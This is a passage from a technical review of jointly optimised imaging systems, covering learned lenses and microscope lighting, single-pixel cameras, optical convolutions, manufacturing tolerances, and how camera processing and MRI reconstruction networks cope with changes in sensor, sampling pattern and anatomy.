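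In simulation, Sitzmann and colleagues' smooth learned lens achieved an average PSNR of 24.3 decibels over 100 test photographs, five distances and three colours. A flat, diffractive version achieved 22.7, compared with 20.2 for the best conventional design and 18.0 for a Fresnel lens. The team then cut the smooth lens on a diamond-turning machine and etched the flat one by photolithography, the process used to make computer chips.

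The built lenses were tested on real scenes, with objects from half a metre to 1.5 or 2 metres away. After deblurring, the whole scene was sharp with little false colour, whereas an ordinary lens was sharp only near its focus. These photographs agree with the simulation, but they do not show how much of the predicted PSNR gain the built lenses achieved. Calculating PSNR requires a perfect reference image, which a real scene does not provide.

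In a second experiment, Sitzmann and colleagues optimised a flat lens so that software could double the resolution of a single picture. The learned surface resembled three interleaved lenses, which should form three slightly shifted copies of the scene. As expected, the manufactured lens cast a light pattern with three bright peaks.

### Lighting cells to find malaria

A microscope's lighting is easier to change than its lens. In *Convolutional neural networks that teach microscopes how to image* (2017), Horstmeyer, Kappes and colleagues placed 29 LEDs under a standard microscope and trained the LEDs' brightness together with a network that detects malaria parasites in red blood cells.

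Each cell was photographed 29 times, with one LED on at a time. Light from different LEDs does not interfere, so a photograph with several LEDs on is the sum of the single-LED photographs, weighted by the LEDs' brightnesses. Training can adjust these weights like any other network weights. Some learned weights were negative, which requires taking two photographs and subtracting one from the other.

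The table gives the average accuracy on real cells. It also includes an earlier simulation, with 25 LEDs, of handwritten digits pressed into almost transparent plastic.

| Lighting | Photographs needed | Real cells | Simulated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre LED | 1 | 90% | 37% |
| One LED off centre | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| All LEDs | 1 | 72% | 97% |
| Opposite sides, subtracted | 2 | 85% | 97% |
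| Learned pattern | 2 | 94% | 98% |
| High-resolution reconstruction | 29 | 96% | not tested |

Among the methods that need one or two photographs, the learned pattern did best both on simulated digits and on cells. The other patterns ranked differently in the two tests. The centre LED was by far the worst for the digits but second best for the cells, probably because the cells were lightly stained and therefore visible in ordinary light. So a simulation that uses a different kind of object from the one to be imaged can lead to a poor choice of lighting.

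Horstmeyer and colleagues got the 94% by adding up real single-LED photographs in software, not by taking photographs under the learned pattern. This changes the noise. Suppose an LED gives 1,000 photons per pixel at full brightness and the learned pattern uses it at 10%. A real photograph would collect 100 photons from it, with noise of 10. The software multiplies 1,000 photons, with noise of 32, by 0.1 and gets 100 with noise of only 3. The learned pattern puts most of its weight on the outer ring of LEDs, whose images are the noisiest, so a real test might give a lower score.

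The cells came from eight slides, and cells from the same slide could appear in both the training and test sets. The labels came from visual inspection of the high-resolution reconstructions, which may partly explain why those reconstructions scored highest. An expert not involved in the experiment agreed with 48 of 50 labels.

Diederich, Wartmann and colleagues (2018), in *Using machine-learning to optimize phase contrast in a low-cost cellphone microscope*, combined a phone with a programmable light source to image transparent samples without staining. *Multi-element microscope optimization by a learned sensing network with composite physical layers* (2020) trained the illumination together with the transmission of the microscope's pupil, the opening that light passes through.

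### A camera with one pixel

In *Deep Feature-specific Imaging*, Lu and Velten (2025) made their learned measurements with a physical camera. Their system, DeepFSI, has a single light detector and an array of tiny mirrors that send part of the scene's light to the detector according to a pattern, or mask. Each reading is therefore a weighted sum of the scene's pixels. A small network identifies a handwritten digit directly from the readings, without reconstructing a picture.

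The usual way to design such masks is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns along which the training pictures vary most. DeepFSI starts from the PCA masks and trains them together with the network, simulating photon noise during training. Each mask pixel covers 768 mirrors, so the array can produce grey values by switching on only some of them. In simulation, rounding the masks to the grey levels this allows made no visible difference.

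For the hardware test, Lu and Velten showed digits on a monitor and used 92 masks for a 1,024-pixel picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 10%. The standard patterns are broad stripes and checks that do not depend on training data.

| Total exposure (seconds) | DeepFSI | PCA masks | Standard patterns | One pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 61 | 55 | 28 |
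| 0.01 | 86 | 43 | 37 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 67 | 27 | 40 | 14 |
| 0.0001 | 33 | 16 | 31 | 11 |

DeepFSI had a large lead at the three longer exposures but was statistically indistinguishable from the standard patterns at the shortest. PCA masks beat the standard patterns in simulation but fell behind them on the hardware at the two shortest exposures. Lu and Velten mention stray light, false counts in the detector and uncertainty about the number of photons as sources of such deviations between simulation and hardware. The simulation also used the best number of masks for each method, while the hardware used 92 for all three.

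The test set contained only ten pictures, one of each digit, and the camera measured each one at least ten times. The 97% therefore measures how reliably the system recognised those ten pictures, and is only weak evidence of how well it would recognise other people's handwriting. Lu and Velten call the results supportive evidence rather than definitive proof.

### A convolution made of light

Optics can also do part of the network's computation. A lens convolves the scene with its PSF, and the first layer of a convolutional network convolves the image with a set of small filters. A lens whose PSF matches one of those filters would therefore compute that part of the layer before the light reaches the sensor.

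*Direct Kernel Optimization* uses metalenses to carry out the first layer of Monodepth2, a network that estimates distance from a single picture. The layer has 64 outputs and three colour inputs, with a filter for each pairing. PSFs cannot be negative, so each filter needs one metalens for its positive part and one for its negative part, for a total of 64 × 3 × 2 = 384 tiny metalenses. The method first trains the network on a computer, then shapes each metalens to reproduce its part of a filter.

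The design exists only in simulation. The metalenses reproduced the filters with a correlation of 0.984, and the average depth error on street scenes was 7.0 metres after 12 hours of training, compared with 11.0 metres after 240 hours when the metalenses and the network were trained jointly. But joint training had to adjust more than 400 million values and did not converge, so the result reflects how much computation it needs, not how good the best joint design would be.

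In earlier work, the same group found that its simulator closely matched the PSFs of manufactured metalenses. This supports the predicted filters but does not test 384 metalenses working together, each behind a narrow-band colour filter. Other groups have built optical front ends, but for simpler tasks such as classifying images.

### Lenses designed with rays

A simulator can also be wrong about the physics. Ray tracing, for example, leaves out diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening. Diffraction turns a point into a spot with a diameter of about 2.44 λN, where λ is the wavelength and N is the focal length divided by the width of the aperture. For green light, a focal length of 2 millimetres and an aperture 0.2 millimetres wide, the spot is 13 micrometres across. Ray tracing could predict a much smaller spot for the same lens, and an optimiser that uses it would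 keep shrinking the predicted spot with little effect on the real image.

In *A Differentiable Wave Optics Model for End-to-End Computational Imaging System Optimization*, Ho, Belhe and colleagues (2024) used simulation to measure the effect of ignoring diffraction during training. They trained lenses together with a U-Net that reconstructs the scene, once with ray tracing and once with a model that adds diffraction, then tested all the systems with diffraction included. The table gives the reconstruction error, where lower is better.

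| Lens | Aperture radius 0.1 mm, rays | Aperture radius 0.1 mm, waves | Aperture radius 0.3 mm, rays | Aperture radius 0.3 mm, waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One element | 0.089 | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| Three elements | 0.148 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| Six aspheric elements | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.071 | 0.067 |

With the narrow aperture, training with wave optics reduced the error by 16 to 28%. The three-element lens trained this way had a shorter focal length, which shrinks the diffraction spot, but its spot in ray tracing was slightly larger. With the wider aperture, diffraction matters less than the lens's other flaws, and wave and ray training gave similar errors. Ho and colleagues found that the remaining differences mainly affect very fine detail, which is rare in ordinary photographs. Ray tracing is therefore adequate for many cameras but risky for very small ones.

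The networks trained with rays also received a kind of blur that was absent from their training, so the table does not separate the effect of a worse lens from that of an unprepared network. None of these lenses was built. Ho and colleagues tested their simulator against one stock lens by shining parallel green light through it and photographing the spot. The SSIM between the simulated and measured spots was 0.78 for light along the axis and 0.85 for light at 15 degrees, so even the better model leaves a visible difference.

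### Errors in making and assembling the optics

A lens surface never exactly matches its designed thickness, and each thickness error changes the phase of the light. Random errors reduce the peak brightness of the PSF to about e^(−σ²) of its ideal value, where σ is the typical phase error in radians. For glass with a refractive index of 1.5 and green light, thickness errors of 50 nanometres give σ = 0.29 and reduce the peak by 8%. Errors of 100 nanometres reduce it by 28%. The lost light spreads into a haze around the peak.

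Assembly adds further errors. With a lens whose focal length is twice the width of its aperture, placing the sensor 10 micrometres too far back blurs each point into a disc 5 micrometres wide, or almost three pixels on a typical phone sensor.

These errors affect every camera, but a jointly trained system has an additional weakness because its network has learned to interpret one particular blur. According to *Tolerance-Aware Deep Optics* (2025), manufacturing errors disrupt this match between optics and software, and most work on jointly trained optics assumes perfect manufacture and assembly. Pinilla, Miri Rostami and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Diffractive Optics Design via Hardware-in-the-Loop Methodology*, also list manufacturing flaws and mismatches between simulation and experiment as limits on the performance of built optics.

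### Closing the gap

The easiest remedy for errors in building a camera is to simulate them during training by randomly perturbing the design at each step. Sitzmann and colleagues did this with the height of their lens surfaces. *Tolerance-Aware Deep Optics* extends the method to errors in both manufacture and assembly, and reports a much smaller gap between the design and the manufactured lens.

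Simulating random assembly errors during training can change which design is selected. Suppose design A has an error of 1.0 when perfectly assembled, and a tilt of t units adds 0.5t². Design B has an error of 1.2 when perfectly assembled, but the tilt adds only 0.1t². Training without tilt selects A. If real tilts have mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit, the average error is 1.5 for A and 1.3 for B, so training with random tilts of that size selects B. However, B is worse than A when the assembly is nearly perfect, so overestimating the tilts can lead training to select B when A would have a lower average error in practice.

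Another remedy is to measure the finished device. For a lens, an engineer photographs a point of light to measure the PSF. A deblurring filter can use the measured PSF immediately, but a network without a built-in deblurring formula needs retraining on pictures that the simulator has blurred with it.

A single PSF measurement is rarely enough for a wide field of view, because the PSF changes across the image. Ho and colleagues simulated a one-element lens with a 30-degree field of view, using a simulation with 969 PSFs as the reference. The SSIM was 0.815 with 9 PSFs and 0.981 with 289. A six-element lens reached 0.998 with only 9, because its blur hardly varied across the image. The simple lenses that joint training could help most are therefore also the hardest to calibrate.

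The third remedy is to train on real captures, which contain all the device's flaws, including those nobody has thought to model. Horstmeyer and colleagues could do this from the start because their forward model was a sum of real photographs. Lu and Velten used a simpler approximation, transforming the training digits to match how they looked from the camera's position. Pinilla and colleagues proposed including the hardware in the optimisation, so that real measurements can correct the simulator while the design is still changing.

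Real captures take a lot of work to collect because each one needs a correct answer, such as a label or a reference image. A network trained on one device may also fit another poorly if the devices differ. Retraining cannot recover detail that the real blur has pushed below the noise.

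## Tests under changed conditions

A jointly trained system can lose accuracy when a hospital buys a new scanner, when a camera's software changes, or when the patients differ from those in the training scans. Such differences between training and use are called distribution shifts. With an explicit model of the acquisition, engineers can simulate a shift and test a network against it in advance. However, building such a model into a network does not guarantee that the network is robust, or that an acquisition learned from one kind of data will work on another.

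There is good evidence for testing under changed conditions, at least for the image processing in cameras. Building explicit physics into a network makes it more robust when the acquisition changes, provided the software receives the correct new formula, but helps much less when the imaged objects change. Results for learned acquisitions conflict, and the largest measured loss came from using an MRI sampling pattern learned on brains to image knees.

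### Twelve versions of each picture

Two cameras with the same sensor can deliver different pictures because their image signal processors (ISPs) differ. Engineers usually test for this by adding artificial noise or blur to finished pictures, or by collecting pictures from many cameras. Collecting pictures is slow and expensive. Adding noise is easier, but it can produce pictures that no camera would deliver, because real noise enters before the processing and is changed by it. For example, a standard brightness curve raises each value to the power 1/2.2. The same error in the raw reading is then about eleven times as large in the finished picture at 1% of full brightness as at 80%, whereas noise added afterwards has the same strength at every brightness.

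Oala and colleagues instead kept the raw data and simulated the processing of other cameras. They made 1,488 calibrated raw recordings, some of blood smears under a microscope, with the white blood cells labelled by experts, and others from a drone, with the cars marked. They processed each recording in twelve ways by combining three demosaicing algorithms, two sharpening methods and two denoising methods. For each way of processing, they trained a network to classify the cells or outline the cars, then tested it on all twelve.

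For comparison, they tested the same networks on Common Corruptions, a widely used set of artificial distortions, at medium strength. They left out distortions that an ISP cannot cause, such as fog and snow. The table gives average accuracy for cells and the overlap between the predicted and true areas (IoU) for cars.

| Task | Same processing as in training | Other processing | Artificial corruptions |
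|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying cells | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Outlining cars | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The cell classifier seems fragile in the artificial test but seems to tolerate most processing changes in the realistic one. It lost much more accuracy with one combination of the demosaicing method of Malvar et al., a sharpening filter and a median denoising filter. The car network was more sensitive to ordinary changes. After it was trained on images processed with the simplest demosaicing method, its IoU fell from 0.70 to 0.67 or 0.66 when only that method changed.

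The two tests also ranked the networks differently. For cells, none of the three best networks under realistic processing were among the three best under artificial corruptions, and for cars only one was. An engineer relying on the artificial test would therefore probably have chosen the wrong network for a change of ISP. The difference in rankings is better evidence for realistic testing than the size of the drops, which depends on how strong the corruptions are and which twelve versions the researchers included.

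The simulation was also used to look for the best training data for a particular destination. For cars, data processed in the same way as the destination's images worked best in the case reported. For cells, data processed with a different demosaicing method did better than the matching data, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

These tests show how a network reacts to a change of ISP but not to a change of microscope. A new microscope also has a different lens, colour filters and sensor, and Oala and colleagues state that their model covers none of these. They did not compare the predicted drops with images from a real second laboratory, so a predicted drop of two points is a poor guide to how the network would perform there.

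### Searching for the settings that break a network

If the ISP is differentiable, a computer can search for harmful settings instead of trying a fixed list. Oala and colleagues froze the trained network and adjusted the settings of the ISP to minimise

λ‖V − Ṽ‖² − L(Ṽ, Y)

V is the picture taken with the original settings, Ṽ is the picture taken with the altered ones, and L is the network's loss given the correct answer Y. The minus sign makes the search raise the loss. The first term penalises visible changes, so a larger λ keeps the altered picture closer to the original. The usual adversarial attack calculates a separate disturbance for each picture, but this search finds one set of settings for all pictures. Its result is therefore a warning about the camera that an operator can act on, such as "do not change the black level".

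Changing all settings together reduced the cell classifier's accuracy the most. The most harmful individual settings to change were the black level (the constant offset that the ISP subtracts from the raw data) and the strength of the noise removal. The size of the change in the picture did not reliably predict the loss of accuracy. In one comparison, altering the noise removal changed the pictures almost twice as much as altering the black level, but the drop in accuracy was about a third smaller. Changes to the sharpening filter altered the pictures without reducing accuracy. The car network lost less accuracy than the cell classifier in the same search.

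The company that trains a network could give its customers a list of settings not to change. The list would be reliable only for the steps included in the model, and making it requires raw data and a full description of the ISP. Gradient search can also miss harmful settings, so the list may be incomplete.

### Training the processing with the network

The same gradients can improve the ISP. Oala and colleagues trained the ISP's settings together with the network and compared the result with an ISP fixed at standard settings. The table gives accuracy for cells and IoU for cars on dim and bright raw data.

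| ISP | Cells, dim | Cells, bright | Cars, dim | Cars, bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Trained with the network | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

These figures are averages over five cross-validation runs and over the steps of training, not final scores. The cell classifier learned faster and more steadily with a trainable ISP. Its validation accuracy was up to 25 points higher during the first half of training, and the standard deviation for dim pictures was 0.09 instead of 0.21. The trainable ISP did not make the car network's training steadier. Oala and colleagues suggest that the blocky, low-resolution outlines of the cars left little to improve.

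The trained ISP sometimes produced pictures with visible artifacts that helped the classifier. One possible explanation is that the pictures changed with the settings, which gave the network more varied training examples. The fixed ISP was also a weak baseline for dim pictures because its standard settings had not been adapted to them. A simple manual adjustment might have closed part of the gap between the two.

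Training directly on raw data, without the ISP, gave an average of 0.75 for cells, as good as the trained ISP on dim pictures. On cars it reached 0.60, which Oala and colleagues judged worse than both ISPs, though they expected further tuning to help. All of these networks were tested on the kind of data they had trained on, so the experiment supports training the processing jointly with the network but does not show that a trained ISP works better than a fixed one after a change of camera.

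### Another camera

Networks that work from raw data depend directly on the sensor. Sensors differ in the number of brightness levels they record and in how their filters respond to each wavelength. Software can rescale the brightness, but no single scaling factor corrects a difference in colour response. The tests of learned colour filters in fog and darkness changed the scenes but used the same simulated sensor for training and testing.

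Later work has tried to make raw processing less dependent on one camera. In *RAW-Adapter*, Cui, Yang and Harada (2025) identify a shortage of data as the main obstacle. Two standard raw datasets contain 4,259 and 2,230 pictures, while ImageNet, a dataset of processed photographs, contains more than a million. A detector trained from scratch on raw data can therefore perform much worse than one that starts from a network trained on processed photographs.

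Cui and colleagues keep the ISP's structure and use small networks to set its parameters for each image, including the brightness gain, denoising blur and white balance. Further layers pass information from the ISP's intermediate steps to the vision network. They also built RAW-Bench, which applies 17 kinds of disturbance to raw data, including changes in light, weather, blur and the camera's colour response. This extends Oala and colleagues' idea beyond the ISP to differences between sensors. Cui and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ISPs and jointly trained systems under these disturbances, and that adding varied raw data to the training improves it further, so an explicit ISP was evidently not enough by itself.

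*UniISP* (2026) trained a learned ISP on pictures from a Sony camera and tested it, without retraining, on low-light pictures from a Nikon. The detection score (mean average precision) was 32.1, which was 2.1 points below that of a detector working directly on raw data. The ISP trained on Nikon pictures did best. The Sony-trained ISP still worked with the other sensor, but it lost its advantage over using raw data directly. One pair of cameras is a small sample.

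*RAWild* (2026) reports that detectors for raw data remain tuned to individual sensors and are brittle when the sensor changes. It proposes building in more physics, with a single curve that adjusts the brightness of the whole picture and a coarse grid of local corrections, so that one detector can accept data with different bit depths, colour responses and exposures.

### A new sampling pattern

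In MRI, the equivalent of a new camera is often a new sampling pattern. Scanner settings vary between hospitals. Joint optimisation also changes the pattern during design, and each change can make the existing reconstruction network obsolete.

Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*, trained two unrolled networks on brain scans sampled along evenly spaced vertical lines of k-space, then tested them on brain scans sampled along horizontal lines. MoDL still reconstructed the images well, but the end-to-end variational network, which is larger, left visible aliasing.

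Both networks contain the same correct physics formula, and Jalal and colleagues trace the difference to the coil sensitivity maps that the formula needs. MoDL received its maps from ESPIRiT, a conventional algorithm that works with many sampling patterns. The variational network estimated its maps with a small extra network trained only on vertical lines. Jalal and colleagues caution that flipping the direction of archived data does not fully reproduce a real horizontal scan and may have made the test easier.

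More recent networks still have this weakness. *UEPS* (2026) reports that learned coil maps become less reliable when conditions change, and that their errors can spread through the reconstruction. It proposes reconstructing each coil's image separately and combining the images at the end. The network then can't learn from comparing coils, but image quality was about the same under the original conditions and better under changed ones.

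Small changes to the sampling pattern can also make reconstruction worse. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test, at an acceleration factor of 6, of a variational network trained on masks whose fully sampled centre took up 5.3% of the lines. Any departure from this share increased both the reconstruction error and the error that a second network predicted for the image. Software could therefore use the predicted error to warn that a scan does not match the training data.

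Supervised training, the usual method, is part of the reason reconstructions get worse when the sampling pattern changes. The learned parts of a supervised network are trained to remove the artifacts of one pattern, and another pattern produces different artifacts. *Re-Visible Dual-Domain Self-Supervised Deep Unfolding Network for MRI Reconstruction* (2025) compared supervised networks with self-supervised ones, which train without complete reference scans. When the pattern changed, the supervised networks degraded markedly, and all the self-supervised networks did better than they did on both brains and knees.

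### Why a generative prior does not depend on the pattern

A generative prior is a network trained only on finished images, so that it can judge how plausible an image is or produce new ones. Jalal and colleagues used this kind of prior to reconstruct scans. Starting from random noise, their method repeats the step

m_new = m + η( s(m) + A*(d − Am)/(σ² + γ²) ) + √(2η) · z

m is the current image, η is the step size, and s(m) is the learned part, which points towards more plausible images. The next term uses the forward model A to make the image fit the measured data d better, as in an unrolled network. σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, γ shrinks to zero over the steps, and z is fresh random noise. Because of z, each run gives a slightly different image that is plausible given the data.

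The sampling pattern appears only in A, and s(m) was trained without one, so when the scanner switches patterns, the software replaces A and keeps s(m). The software also replaces A in an unrolled network, but the network's learned parts were trained on images containing the old pattern's artifacts.

In *Stable Deep MRI Reconstruction using Generative Priors*, Zach, Knoll and Pock (2023) trained a generative prior on 5,324 knee images and a U-Net on knee scans with a quarter of the k-space lines, then tested both with other sampling patterns. The table gives the PSNR in decibels. Total variation is a classical method that favours smooth regions with sharp edges and needs no training images.

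| Pattern (acceleration factor) | Total variation | U-Net | Generative prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, as in the U-Net's training (4) | 31.5 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| Spiral (about 5) | 31.3 | 27.8 | 35.4 |
| Radial (about 6) | 32.9 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Random points (3) | 20.8 | 19.5 | 30.9 |

The U-Net beat total variation only on the pattern it had trained on. With spirals, its images also contained anatomical details that were not in the data. The generative prior stayed within half a decibel across lines, spirals and radial spokes. The random pattern was hardest because it does not sample the centre of k-space more densely than the rest, so the software has to infer the broad shape of the knee from prior knowledge.

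The U-Net is a weak baseline because it cleans up a finished image without checking it against the measured data. The simulation was also easier than a real scan, with one coil and no phase. The comparison is convincing evidence that a network trained for one sampling pattern fails on others, but weaker evidence of how much a generative prior outperforms a good unrolled network. Jalal and colleagues made that comparison with multi-coil data. Their method kept its quality with horizontal lines, and MoDL came closest among the trained networks.

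This flexibility makes reconstruction slower. In 2021, Jalal and colleagues needed 16 minutes to reconstruct a high-resolution brain scan, compared with a few seconds for an unrolled network. Zach and colleagues reduced this to about 5 seconds for a multi-coil image by computing only the most probable image. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, a 2024 review by Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, lists flexibility towards changes in the forward model as a major advantage of generative methods. It also notes that the top-performing methods in the 2020 fastMRI challenge were all networks trained end to end.

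More recent methods still rely on this separation. *Measured-Subspace Consistency* (2026) adds a step that keeps the measured part of k-space at its measured values. It needed no new settings across four types of mask and acceleration factors from 4 to 15. Without the step, some generative methods produce images that differ from one another even in the measured part of k-space.

A prior that does not depend on the pattern would also simplify joint optimisation, since the designer could change the pattern without retraining the reconstruction. But if a pattern does not suit a new object, a flexible reconstruction can only reduce the resulting errors, not eliminate them.

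### A new part of the body

Changing the anatomy is harder than changing the sampling pattern, because what a network has learned about how images look may be wrong for the new anatomy. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) compared a U-Net, a variational network, a classical method based on sparsity, and a network that fits each scan from scratch without training images. At an acceleration factor of 4, it tested all four on shifts from brains to knees, from knees to brains, and from the fastMRI knees to 18 knee scans from Stanford with thinner slices and more noise.

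All four methods lost similar amounts of quality under the new conditions, and their ranking mostly stayed the same. The loss was surprising for the sparsity method, which learns nothing about anatomy. However, that method has a setting for how strongly to favour sparse images, and the best value for knees is not the best for brains.

Darestani and colleagues also collected the 100 knee images, out of 995, on which a fifth network had done worst. All four methods did worse on these too, which suggests that the images are inherently difficult, probably because they contain more fine detail. In the Stanford test, the before and after scores come from different knees, so part of the loss common to all the methods may reflect noisier scans rather than a failure to generalise. The swap between brains and knees is the cleaner comparison, because the researchers scored the same images with methods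 trained or tuned on each anatomy.

The variational network contains the MRI formula and the U-Net does not, yet their losses were similar, and both left aliasing in some brain images after training on knees. This is evidence against the idea that built-in physics protects a network from new anatomy. The error bounds for CT suggest that known formulas reduce the number of training images a network needs, but the formulas contain no information about what a brain looks like.

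Jalal and colleagues found larger differences between methods. When they tested methods tuned on brain scans on abdominal scans, the generative prior, MoDL and the classical sparsity method held up, while the variational network and the untrained network did much worse. The abdominal scans also used a different sampling pattern, and Darestani and colleagues had adjusted the resolution of the Stanford data by hand because the variational network failed without it. The larger loss in Jalal and colleagues' abdominal test may therefore come from the acquisition as much as from the anatomy. Knees were the hardest test for every method, partly because the scans were noisy, but the generative prior was still the best at acceleration factors of 2 and 4.

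Jalal and colleagues use a theorem about random measurements to explain how a prior trained on brains can reconstruct an abdomen. If a tiny fraction p of the images that the prior could generate resemble abdomens, the scan needs extra measurements in proportion to log(1/p), which grows very slowly as p shrinks. When p is one in a million, log(1/p) is about 14. The measurements rule out the brains, so the prior only has to give some probability to images of other anatomy.

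The theorem assumes that every measurement mixes all the pixels with random weights. An MRI scanner instead measures Fourier coefficients, and Jalal and colleagues point out that the theorem is then false for some images. If an image consists of only a few wave patterns and the scanner misses them, the measurements contain almost no information about it, and the reconstruction depends on the prior. The evidence for robustness in MRI therefore comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

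Later results confirm that generative priors transfer better than networks trained end to end, but the priors still lose some accuracy. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) tested a prior on brain images that differed from its training images in both anatomy and contrast. The prior beat total variation by about 2 decibels with every k-space pattern, and it also beat an end-to-end variational network. *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) adjusted a knee-trained prior to each brain scan at an acceleration factor of 8. This gained 1.19 decibels over DDS, an existing diffusion method, so an unadjusted prior is probably still somewhat biased toward its training anatomy.

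*Resolution-Robust 3D MRI Reconstruction with 2D Diffusion Priors* (2024) found that generative reconstruction of three-dimensional scans is quite sensitive to changes in resolution. Training on images of many resolutions worked better than any of the several more elaborate methods the researchers tried for converting between resolutions.

### Moving a learned pattern

Training a sampling pattern fits the measurements, as well as the network, to one kind of image, so the pattern may not suit other kinds. *AutoSamp* tests this directly by learning one pattern from brain scans and one from knee scans, then using both on knees. It pairs the brain pattern with the network trained for knees, and separately with the brain network after further training on knees. The table compares the results with those of a Poisson-disc pattern, a hand-made design that keeps its samples apart and has its own network.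 Scores are PSNR in decibels.

| Acceleration | Knee pattern | Poisson-disc pattern | Brain pattern, knee network | Brain pattern, network retrained on knees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.2 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 39.0 |
| 10 | 36.0 | 33.9 | 27.8 | 32.1 |
| 15 | 33.9 | 33.1 | 21.1 | 31.4 |
| 20 | 33.0 | 32.3 | 29.3 | 30.3 |

At a factor of 5, the brain pattern caused a loss of 18.6 decibels with the existing knee network. Retraining the network recovered 13.3 of these, so most of the loss occurred because the network had not been trained on the pattern. The remaining 5.2 decibels are a better measure of how badly the pattern suits knees. Even with retraining, the learned brain pattern was 0.8 to 2.1 decibels worse on knees than the hand-made one at every factor.

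Anatomy may not explain all of the loss. The scanner left out the corners of k-space, about 21% of the grid, in the knee collection but not in the brain collection. A sampling pattern learned on the brain data could waste samples in corners where the knee data are empty. The brain collection also had only four people for training, and the brain and knee scans used different coils.

The number of coils and the noise level also affect the learned pattern. The learned samples looked randomly scattered with a single coil and were more evenly spaced with several. Stronger simulated noise moved them towards the centre of k-space, because noise swamps the weak signal further out. A pattern learned for a quiet scanner might waste scan time on unusable readings in a noisier one, though the experiments did not test patterns at noise levels different from those they were learned at.

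Smaller changes did little harm. Rounding every sample to the nearest grid point, without retraining the network, reduced reconstruction quality by at most 0.8 decibels, and by almost nothing at factors of 15 and 20. The learned pattern also outperformed the Poisson-disc pattern with a classical reconstruction method that was not used in training, by 5.0 decibels at a factor of 5 but only 0.3 at a factor of 20.

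Wattad and colleagues report a more optimistic result, that learned patterns keep their lead over fixed ones on a second collection of brain scans (M4Raw). They trained a U-Net and a vision transformer on fastMRI brain scans, each once with a fixed pattern and once with a learned one. On the fastMRI scans, learning the pattern gained 0.5 to 0.8 decibels with straight lines and 2.0 to 5.2 decibels with radial paths.

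The two results are compatible because Wattad and colleagues changed the collection but not the organ. They also measured the difference in PSNR between two models on the new scans, not how much quality each model lost. Suppose a learned pattern scores 33 decibels on the old scans and 30 on the new ones, while a fixed pattern scores 31 and 29. The learned pattern is better on both sets but loses more. A lead that persists on the new scans is useful and agrees with the stable rankings that Darestani and colleagues found, but it does not show that learning the pattern reduces the effect of the shift.

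The preparation of the test scans may also have favoured some patterns. The researchers enlarged the M4Raw images from 256 to 320 pixels, which leaves roughly the outer fifth of k-space nearly empty, so patterns that concentrate on the centre waste fewer samples. They also combined the coils into one image before simulating the scan, so the test leaves out the differences between coils that make it hard to swap one real scanner for another.

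Wattad and colleagues also proposed disturbing the sampling positions during training. In half of the training examples, they moved each line of k-space by a random distance, typically about 10 of the 320 positions, or shifted the samples in the direction that most increased the error. The disturbance grew over the first four passes through the data and then faded. Random shifts lowered the PSNR on the original scans by 0.05 to 1.7 decibels. They report that on the new scans, training with disturbed positions worked better than adding noise to the images and also helped networks with fixed patterns. This robustness therefore comes from the varied training rather than the learned pattern.

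A real scan can differ from the training data in several ways at once. *AutoSamp* tested its knee pattern on a 3-tesla scanner with an 18-channel coil, although the training scans had 8 channels, and kept the other scan settings the same. At an acceleration factor of 10, the scan took 5 minutes and 18 seconds instead of 53 minutes and 20 seconds, and the images were sharper than with the Poisson-disc pattern. This suggests that a learned pattern can work with a new coil when the anatomy and protocol stay the same, but the evidence is a visual comparison, because there was no complete scan to score the images against.
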